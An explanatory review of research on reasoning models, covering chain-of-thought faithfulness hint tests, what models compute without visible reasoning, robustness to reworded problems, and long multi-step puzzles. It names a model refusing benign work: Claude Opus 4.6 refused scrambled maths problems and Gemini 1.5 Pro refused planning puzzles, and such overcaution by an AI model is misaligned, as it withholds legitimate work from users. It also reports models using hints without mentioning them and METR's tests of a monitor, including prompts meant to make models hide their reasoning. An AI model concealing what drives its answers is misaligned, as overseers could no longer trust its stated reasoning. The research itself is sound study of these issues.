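The best-known version is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), which used six kinds of hint, including a remark by the user, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and what looks like leaked code from the program that marks the test. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. In a related experiment, reinforcement learning made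 models use hints more, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. A keyword search found that about 87.5% of the thinking passages acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user did.

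Although the rates are low, Chua and Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

The exact percentages deserve little trust. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post based on experiments run by an automated system from Redwood Research, tested thirty models and couldn't reproduce the figures for DeepSeek-R1. One reason may be the choice of judge, the second AI model that reads each chain and decides whether it adequately acknowledges the hint's role. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, R1's rate was close to the original figure. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same transcripts to be much more faithful. Young cites a similar problem, in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

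Some apparent unfaithfulness also arises because the model solves the question on a second attempt, without using the hint. When the hint is correct, the test can only count questions that the model first got wrong, and a model sometimes gets those right when asked again. Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 31% of the time without any hint. In the Redwood experiments, all thirty models were more faithful when they followed a wrong hint than when they followed a right one. Removing questions that a model could sometimes solve unaided reduced the median gap from 34 points to 19.

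Anthropic had written in the documentation for several Claude models that this kind of test no longer worked because newer models rarely used the hints. The Redwood post found that newer models still use them, though less often than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But OpenAI shows only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out hints that the full chain mentioned.

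Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that a chain of thought is a short summary of a lot of parallel computation, so it can leave something out and still be accurate about the rest. On three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the chains counted as unfaithful under the hint test. They then replaced those chains with three dots. With the professor hint, one model's answer changed in roughly 20–40% of cases, so those chains had mattered even though they didn't mention the hint. For the other two models, the figure was mostly below 20%.

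They also adapted pass@k to count mentions of the hint instead of correct answers. For one model, at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint about 90% of the time, which they take as a sign that the chains were incomplete rather than unfaithful. That seems too generous, because a model that mentions the hint in only 10% of its chains would reach 81% with 16 independent tries, and someone who reads a single chain would still see no mention of the hint nine times out of ten. For hints in metadata or visual markers, more samples made almost no difference.

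### Looking for steps that aren't written

A more direct approach is to examine the model's internal activity. Zaman and Srivastava used a method called the logit lens, which converts the numbers inside an intermediate layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. In chains that never mention the professor, they looked for places where "professor" or "Stanford" was among the top five words at some layer. This shows where information about the hint may be present, but not whether it affects the answer.

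They used causal mediation analysis for that. A hint can affect the answer directly, because it stays in the model's input, or indirectly, by changing the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. To separate the two effects, the analysis varies either the hint or the chain while holding the other fixed. Part of the hint's influence passed through chains that didn't mention it. The content of these chains helped to produce the answer, so they weren't just excuses added afterwards, but they would still have misled a reader about why the model chose that answer. A later version of Zaman and Srivastava's paper extends the comparison of tests to reasoning models.

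### When the model can't do without the steps

The hint "A professor thinks the answer is A" gives the answer directly, so a model can use it to pick A in a single pass through its layers, without writing anything about it. If models rarely mention hints like this, that doesn't show whether they could also hide reasoning that is too long for a single pass.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025) tested the harder case on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The researchers collected mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept those that the model got wrong in all ten attempts. They then gave the model a clue to the answer. If it now got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue, because it could hardly have guessed the number.

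The 131 clues varied in difficulty. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin-like filler text, plus 4,002. In another, two colleagues discussed a riddle about a donkey eating pasta, and the answer was the riddle's solution plus four. To measure how hard each clue was, METR asked the model to solve it without a chain of thought. The three clues copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model. Other clues were so hard that the model solved them at most 1% of the time this way.

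For clues that the model needed a chain of thought to use, METR found only three runs out of 21,272 in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the hint test's, because a chain passes if it works through the clue's arithmetic, even if the model claims that the numbers came from a dream. When the model had to say that it was using a clue, it wasn't reliably faithful even on complex clues.

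The looser standard is enough for some kinds of monitoring. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the model's output, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the model had solved the problem honestly. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. Even when the clues were trivial, it caught about 99% of the runs that used them.

With a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, most alarms are false when bad behaviour is rare. If 100 out of 100,000 runs used a forbidden clue, such a detector would catch about 99 of them and raise about 3,800 false alarms. The models also needed an unnatural prompt to use the clues consistently. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. That prompt may also have made the models more open about using the clues. METR did try prompts designed to make the models hide their reasoning, and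 reports that the results held up under a modest amount of such prompting.

So a model can leave an easy hint out of its written reasoning even if it would write out the steps for a hard one. But what counts as hard depends on the model. A clue that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to work out in writing could be trivial for a later model, and then there would be no reason to expect it in the later model's chain of thought.

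### What GPT-6 Astra can do without a chain of thought

In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how well OpenAI's model performs without writing out its reasoning first. The researchers told the model to give its final answer as the first token of its reply on 37 benchmarks, and confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens. The older GPT-5.5 had taken the same benchmarks under similar conditions, but with a different prompt.

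| Benchmark, without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra scored higher on GPQA Diamond without a chain of thought than o1 did with one (77.3%). Astra also followed chains of up to ten look-ups, in which each result determines where to look next, without writing down the intermediate results. This shows that a model can do several dependent steps that nobody can read. It is consistent with Merrill and Sabharwal's limit, which applies as the chain of look-ups grows without end.

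The researchers also tried to express the result as a 50% time horizon, the measure METR uses. The estimate depends heavily on which of the 31 short-answer benchmarks they include and whether they add harder ones.

| Tasks counted | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 benchmarks | 150 minutes |
| The same, plus ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks, scored at 0% | 19 minutes |
| Only benchmarks that Astra hadn't nearly maxed out | 9.2 minutes |

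To estimate a time horizon, the researchers fit a curve of success rate against task length and find where it falls to 50%. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. The curve was therefore almost flat, and a small change in the data could move the 50% point by hours. Adding imaginary failures on tasks of 2 to 96 hours lowers the curve for long tasks. Dropping the benchmarks that Astra had maxed out removes much of its best work, so the resulting estimate of 9.2 minutes is probably too low.

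A commenter on the post objected, correctly, that the imaginary benchmarks are a guess. The researchers replied that Astra would surely fail some very long tasks without writing, given how badly it does on sudoku. The median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours when they used other assumptions about the number of imaginary benchmarks and how long their tasks took. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes, and they cite an estimate of 30 minutes from the UK's AI Security Institute, based on mathematics alone. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes. A forecast from the same line of research earlier in the year was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

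At an 80% success rate, Astra's horizon is only about 1 to 1.5 minutes, and it depends much less on the choice of tasks. Astra still seems to need its chain of thought to get longer tasks right most of the time.

Meaningless text can also help Astra. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, its score on competition mathematics rose by 12.4 points. The model didn't choose those numbers, so they can't have held its intermediate results. They may have helped by giving its layers more positions to work on in parallel. The gain on GPQA Diamond was only 3.7 points, and adding just ten numbers lowered the score on one test of strategic reasoning by 14.2 points. Dots did not work as a replacement for a chain of thought in the 2023 Claude models, but in Astra, some of the benefit of a long chain on mathematics could come from its length alone.

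## Does the reasoning survive rewording and changed details?

A model could write out sensible steps, and even depend on them, while only following the solution to a similar problem in its training data. To test for this, researchers change a problem's names, numbers or wording, or add an irrelevant detail, while keeping the required steps and the difficulty the same. They then check whether accuracy drops.

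### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a problem says that Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5. A model that works out the answer should do about as well when the problem is changed so that Boris has 31 pears and gives away 8. A model that recalls similar problems should do worse as the new version becomes less like the problems it has seen, and worst when the new version looks like a familiar problem but needs a different solution.

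A model that has learned a general pattern from thousands of subtraction problems will also solve versions with new names and numbers, so getting those right doesn't rule out pattern-matching. A model can also fail because it misread the question. Small drops in score may be chance, since a model that is right 95% of the time will score between about 91% and 99% on most sets of 100 questions.

### School mathematics with new numbers

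In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. For a harder test, GSM-NoOp, they added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
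| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models, but 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical new set, possibly because of contamination. Changing only the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. After critics objected to their statistics, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that the drops from new names and numbers would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

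Adding an irrelevant statement lowers scores much more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. First showing models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra statement generally didn't help, although some weaker models improved a lot.

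### Failed reasoning, misreading and ambiguous questions

Some of these questions are less clear than the one about kiwis. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyers intend to give away three loaves and two muffins. The official answer is $60, which counts the donated items. o1-preview and o1-mini left them out and answered $39. The word "if" suggests that reading, and a careful person might give the same answer.

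Another question lists the current prices of school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. This question isn't ambiguous, so the model either misread it or treated every number as necessary.

School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so assuming that every number matters usually works. People also make more errors when a word problem includes irrelevant details. A fair comparison between models and people would need people's scores on the same questions. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) suggests testing people on the GSM-Symbolic problems that all three of its methods failed to solve, to find out whether the failures come from the models or the questions.

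Adding typos makes misreading easier to isolate, because they don't change the required reasoning as long as the text is still legible. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 in its standard mode scored 97% on 100 GSM8K questions. One kind of typo reduced this to 93% and another to 82%. Keyboard errors lowered the model's scores more in thinking mode, by an average of 14.7 points across the benchmarks, compared with about 9 in standard mode.

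### Alice's brothers and sisters

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used control problems to check whether models could read a problem and do its arithmetic. Each begins "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters" and ends with a different question.

| Question | Answer | Role |
|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | M + 1 | Main problem |
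| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Control |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Control |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Control |

The answer to the main problem is seven with three brothers and six sisters, and two with four brothers and one sister. The numbers never go above seven, so no version should be harder than another.

Yet in 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 answered one correctly almost every time and another almost never. A model with an even chance of success would normally get between 37% and 63% of 60 attempts right, so luck can't explain the difference. On the control questions, these differences mostly disappeared, so the models could follow family relationships, add small numbers and count Alice as a girl. But they couldn't reliably combine these steps to work out the answer from the brother's point of view.

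Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem became public, solved nearly every version but did badly on a close variant that mentions both Alice and Bob and wasn't yet public. Nezhurina and colleagues reproduced this pattern by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the original problem. Llama's accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions but remained poor on the variant.

The tests of reasoning models used newer problems. One replaces the siblings in the earlier problem with male and female friends, adds a sentence to remove ambiguity, and comes in six versions with different numbers.

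| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends problem, average |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

The scores behind these averages varied widely between versions, including for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models still did much better than ordinary ones. Across this problem and two harder ones, the largest ordinary models averaged below 20%, most reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters between 30% and 60%, and o1-preview and o3-mini above 70%. o1-preview's scores also varied much less between versions, though it may have seen similar problems in training.

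Swings between versions can't explain the distilled Qwen model's 0.3%, because it failed on every version. It probably made the same mistake each time, which would be a serious fault in a model that solves 73% of AIME questions. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the problems are variations on a single idea, so the results can't show how common such gaps are.

### Planning problems in disguise

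Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld has the same problems but replaces the action names with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast". The new names should make no difference to a solver that works from the stated rules.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave models 600 plain problems and 600 disguised ones, each with three to five blocks. The best ordinary model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no ordinary model solved even 5% of the disguised ones. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the prompt explained what each disguised word stood for.

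o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. With random strings for names, it solved 37.3%, although that version also used a more formal prompt. It wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable random-string problems impossible. On a delivery-planning puzzle, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar fall for o1-preview, from 94% to 52%. Recall alone would have left the model close to zero, like its predecessors, while a model that relied only on the rules wouldn't have lost 45 points because the verbs changed.

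This weakness has since shrunk considerably. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight kinds of planning problem, some with hundreds of blocks, and made a copy of each task with the names replaced by random strings. A program checked every plan.

| Model | Solved, normal names | Solved, random strings | Change |
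|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

The best conventional planning program, which disguises don't affect, solved 234 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, wrote much longer chains of thought for the disguised tasks, and in them it often recognised the puzzle from its structure even though every name was random. For example, it identified Sokoban, a box-pushing game. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, because the disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven both in the four kinds it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it didn't (from 141 to 134).

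*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld problems and GPT-5.4 only 33.3%, both without outside planning software. The disguise may not explain GPT-5.4's low score, because the model also solved just 21.3% of a set of undisguised warehouse problems. Another AI model graded each plan by comparing it with a reference answer, which is less reliable than checking the plan with a program.

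### A small world of letters

Outsiders don't know what data commercial models were trained on, so a model may have already seen a problem that was meant to be new. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this by training small models from scratch in an artificial setting they call DataAlchemy. The problems apply two operations to short strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem names a sequence of operations, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

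| What the test contained | Entire solution correct |
|---|---|
| The combinations used in training | 100% |
| A new combination of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| A familiar operation with a new one | 0% |
| Only new operations | 0% |

In one test, a model was trained on every pair of text operations except one, which shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then does the same again. Given that pair, it wrote the correct intermediate string every time but the correct final answer in only 0.01% of cases. It tended to follow the most similar pair from its training. For APPLE, it would correctly write NCCYR but then move the first letter to the end, giving CCYRN, instead of shifting the letters again to get back to APPLE.

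The reverse also happened when a model trained only on the shift followed by the move was tested on the opposite order. It got every answer right and every intermediate string wrong. Both orders give the same result, so the model could apply the steps in the order it had learned and still reach the correct answer.

Changes in length and format caused failures too. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to move toward the familiar length. Models also failed when a problem needed a number of steps that wasn't in their training data. Inserting a stray token into the question hurt performance more than deleting or replacing one, and changes to the letters and the names of the operations hurt most. A model quickly learned a missing combination when it was retrained with examples that made up only around 0.015% of the data.

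Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical bound on how badly a model can do on new data:

expected test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

Here B is the largest possible loss on one problem, and Δ measures how much the training and test data differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The formula is correct but doesn't predict failure. When no test problem could have appeared in training, Δ is 1 and the upper bound on the loss is more than 2B, twice the largest loss possible, so a model could still get a perfect score.

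The experiment trained a small model on toy data, so it may reveal little about large models. Training on only two operations does little to teach a model what "apply the next operation" means in general, whereas a large model's training data describes thousands of procedures. The tests with new operations are also unfair, because nothing in the training data explains what the new symbol does, and a person would fail them too. The new combinations of familiar operations are a better test.

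Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting may miss much of the richness of natural language. They also trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and found similar trends. But these models learned by imitating worked solutions, without the reinforcement learning used to create reasoning models.

### Retests on newer models

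If the results for letters applied directly to large models, those models should struggle with any unfamiliar manipulation of text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AIME questions from 2024 and 2025. It kept the mathematics the same but altered the text in 13 ways, such as reversing every word, alternating the words of two problems, or writing the question in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained the rule where a change needed decoding.

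GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The drops were far larger for open models, averaging 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B. Accuracy held up fairly well for all the models when only the words changed. The worst failures came from changes that split words into single characters, which models don't normally see because they read text in larger tokens. These failures reflect trouble reading the question at least as much as trouble reasoning. The models also had to decode and solve each problem within 32,000 tokens, and answers cut off at that limit counted as wrong.

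Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. Gemini 1.5 Pro also refused the Mystery Blocksworld problems in 2024, on the grounds that an answer would be harmful. Refusals make a model less useful but aren't evidence about how it reasons.

There is less evidence on irrelevant details. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added distracting context to the 100 questions on which GSM-Symbolic is based. Accuracy collapsed for GPT-4o-mini but not for the newer o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both newer models date from 2025, and the distractions differed from those in GSM-NoOp, so the result doesn't show whether a late-2026 flagship would still make the GSM-NoOp error of subtracting the smaller kiwis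 from the total.

Misleading details still reduce models' accuracy. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested models in long scientific dialogues with misleading turns, such as appeals to authority or claims that confuse correlation with causation, and both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 lost accuracy. Rejecting a false suggestion is harder than ignoring an irrelevant detail.

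## What happens when a problem needs more steps?

Besides rewording problems, researchers have increased the size of a puzzle while keeping its rules fixed, to see whether a model that can follow a procedure for ten steps can follow it for a thousand.

### The arithmetic of compounding error

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of discs of different sizes on the first. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move N discs, the solver moves the top N − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N discs need 2^N − 1 moves.

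Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the other moves, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting s moves in a row right is p^s.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

If a model gets each step right with probability p, it succeeds half the time on runs of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely show on an ordinary benchmark, yet it makes the run ten times as long. Requiring success 80% of the time changes the 0.5 to 0.8, which shortens every run by about two-thirds.

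So when a model's score falls to zero on long puzzles, it may still be making mistakes at the same low rate per step as on short ones. Only errors that this formula doesn't predict would show that something else has gone wrong.

### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size. Several of the researchers had also worked on GSM-Symbolic.

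| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N discs to another peg | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Roughly in proportion to N |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack | Roughly in proportion to N |

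"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a program checked every move.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, both kinds scored zero, so thinking had only raised the puzzle size at which the models failed.

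The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until they neared the point of collapse. Then the chains became shorter, even though most were far below the token limit. This pattern was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues also extracted the attempted solutions from Claude's chains of thought. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. It found the solution late on medium puzzles and never on hard ones.

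They then put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, expecting that following a method would be easier than inventing one. The models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before, on both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Hanoi method is famous and the models probably knew it already. The Checker Jumping pseudocode describes a search that tries legal moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it would still have to find the solution.

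Compounding error accounts for part of the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight discs, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate, it would succeed in about 3% of attempts with nine discs, and R1 did collapse at nine.

The formula doesn't explain all the results, though. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point however many discs the tower has. Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with ten. It also solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed a River Crossing problem that takes 11, making its first mistake at about move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

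### Did the models run out of room?

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. It argues that the Hanoi results reflect limits on output length. At about ten tokens per move, the solution takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and 82,000 for 13, so a model limited to 64,000 can't list the solution for 13.

But the final list of moves for eight discs takes only about 2,600 tokens, and most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine discs. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that models stop early by choice. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. Shojaee and colleagues removed the towers with more than 12 discs from their revised paper. They also replied that the first wrong move with eight discs typically came at about move 40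 of 255, an error that stopping early doesn't explain.

When rerun at temperature zero, where it always picks its most probable token, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight discs instead of nine, so randomness in choosing tokens wasn't the main cause. Errors could still have compounded, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

Two other replications examined the effect of answer length. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models a limit of 30,000 tokens for Tower of Hanoi, and none of their answers reached it. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position it had reached. Each reply could be short, but the model still failed consistently from about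 eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four discs and mostly made legal moves back and forth without making progress.

Those results make the output limit an unlikely explanation for the collapse at eight discs. They don't show that Gemini failed at following a procedure, because the prompts were close to Apple's originals, which don't state the strategy. Gemini had to work out the plan again from a half-finished position each time. Each size also had only ten trials.

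### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's second objection is correct. Apple's original River Crossing test included problems with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which are impossible to solve. A model that correctly said so would have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these problems and replied that the models they tested had mostly collapsed by three pairs already.

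Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions, again with ten trials each. It reliably solved the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. The solution repeats the same round trip, for 197 crossings in all, and every actor stays with their own agent throughout. The model did worst with five pairs and three seats, where few solutions exist and each needs precise planning.

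Gemini also had little trouble with three pairs and two seats, the size at which the models Apple tested had mostly failed. Their failure therefore reflects those models more than reasoning models in general. But a model can evidently repeat a simple pattern nearly 200 times and still have trouble with a much shorter problem that has few paths to a solution.

### Is writing out every move a fair test?

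Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000. Lawsen says there were too few trials for solid statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about whether a model understands the puzzle. They compare a model that writes one to a student who uses software in an exam on integration.

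The program shows that a model can write a program for a procedure it can't carry out step by step. If the user just wants the discs moved, the program is the better answer. Carrying out the steps matters when no program can do them, for example when someone checks 300 contracts for an unusual clause and has to judge each one. Tower of Hanoi is a rather artificial stand-in for such work, but every step has a known right answer.

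### Following a plan without having to make one

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it didn't have to plan or recall anything from training.

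Nearly all the models tested got the first step right almost every time. But when Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, had to answer without thinking, it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, although the task needs no extra knowledge.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. The longer input might explain the drop, or the model's earlier mistakes might cause new ones. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and then measured accuracy at turn 100. The model made more errors when the history contained more of them, an effect they call self-conditioning. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfectly accurate at turn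 100, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

A plausible reason is that language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

Thinking before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have shifted them from continuing a pattern toward getting the answer right. Or the cause may be that the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model starts afresh each time. Deleting old turns also helped models that don't think, but this works only if the next step needs nothing but the current total. Telling models to recheck their earlier work helped some at first, but it used up the context window, and the Qwen3 thinking models made mistakes while checking.

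The researchers also searched for the longest list of words that models, given the whole list at once, could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 could add up only a handful. The last column below shows accuracy per step for models that think, calculated from their results with the compounding formula.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
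|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5's run was 18 times as long as Gemini's, though their implied accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. Short tests can make progress look slow while the length of task a model can finish is growing fast, which is the "illusion" in the paper's title.

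A model could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel, so the researchers repeated the test with matrix multiplication, which seems to need sequential steps. Without a chain of thought, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices. Thinking helped a great deal, as it had with addition. The researchers are cautious about applying these results to real work, where a task may have several correct plans and a model can often undo a mistake. They think doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

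### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would have practically no chance of completing every move correctly on its own.

Their system, MAKER, calls the model separately for each move. The model receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Software passes that position on to the next call. The model sees nothing else from its earlier work, so a history of mistakes can't make it more likely to make another.

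MAKER also takes votes. It asks for the same move several times until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is 99.9% accurate, requiring a lead of two votes leaves about one wrong decision per million, which gives a 35% chance of finishing all the moves. A lead of three raises that chance to 99.9%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so high reliability takes fairly few extra votes. If the model gave several moves per call, the computation needed would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call, because votes would have to match on whole sequences.

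Voting works only if the attempts don't share the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that very long or badly formatted replies were often confused. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. MAKER therefore discards replies that exceed 750 tokens or break the format, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

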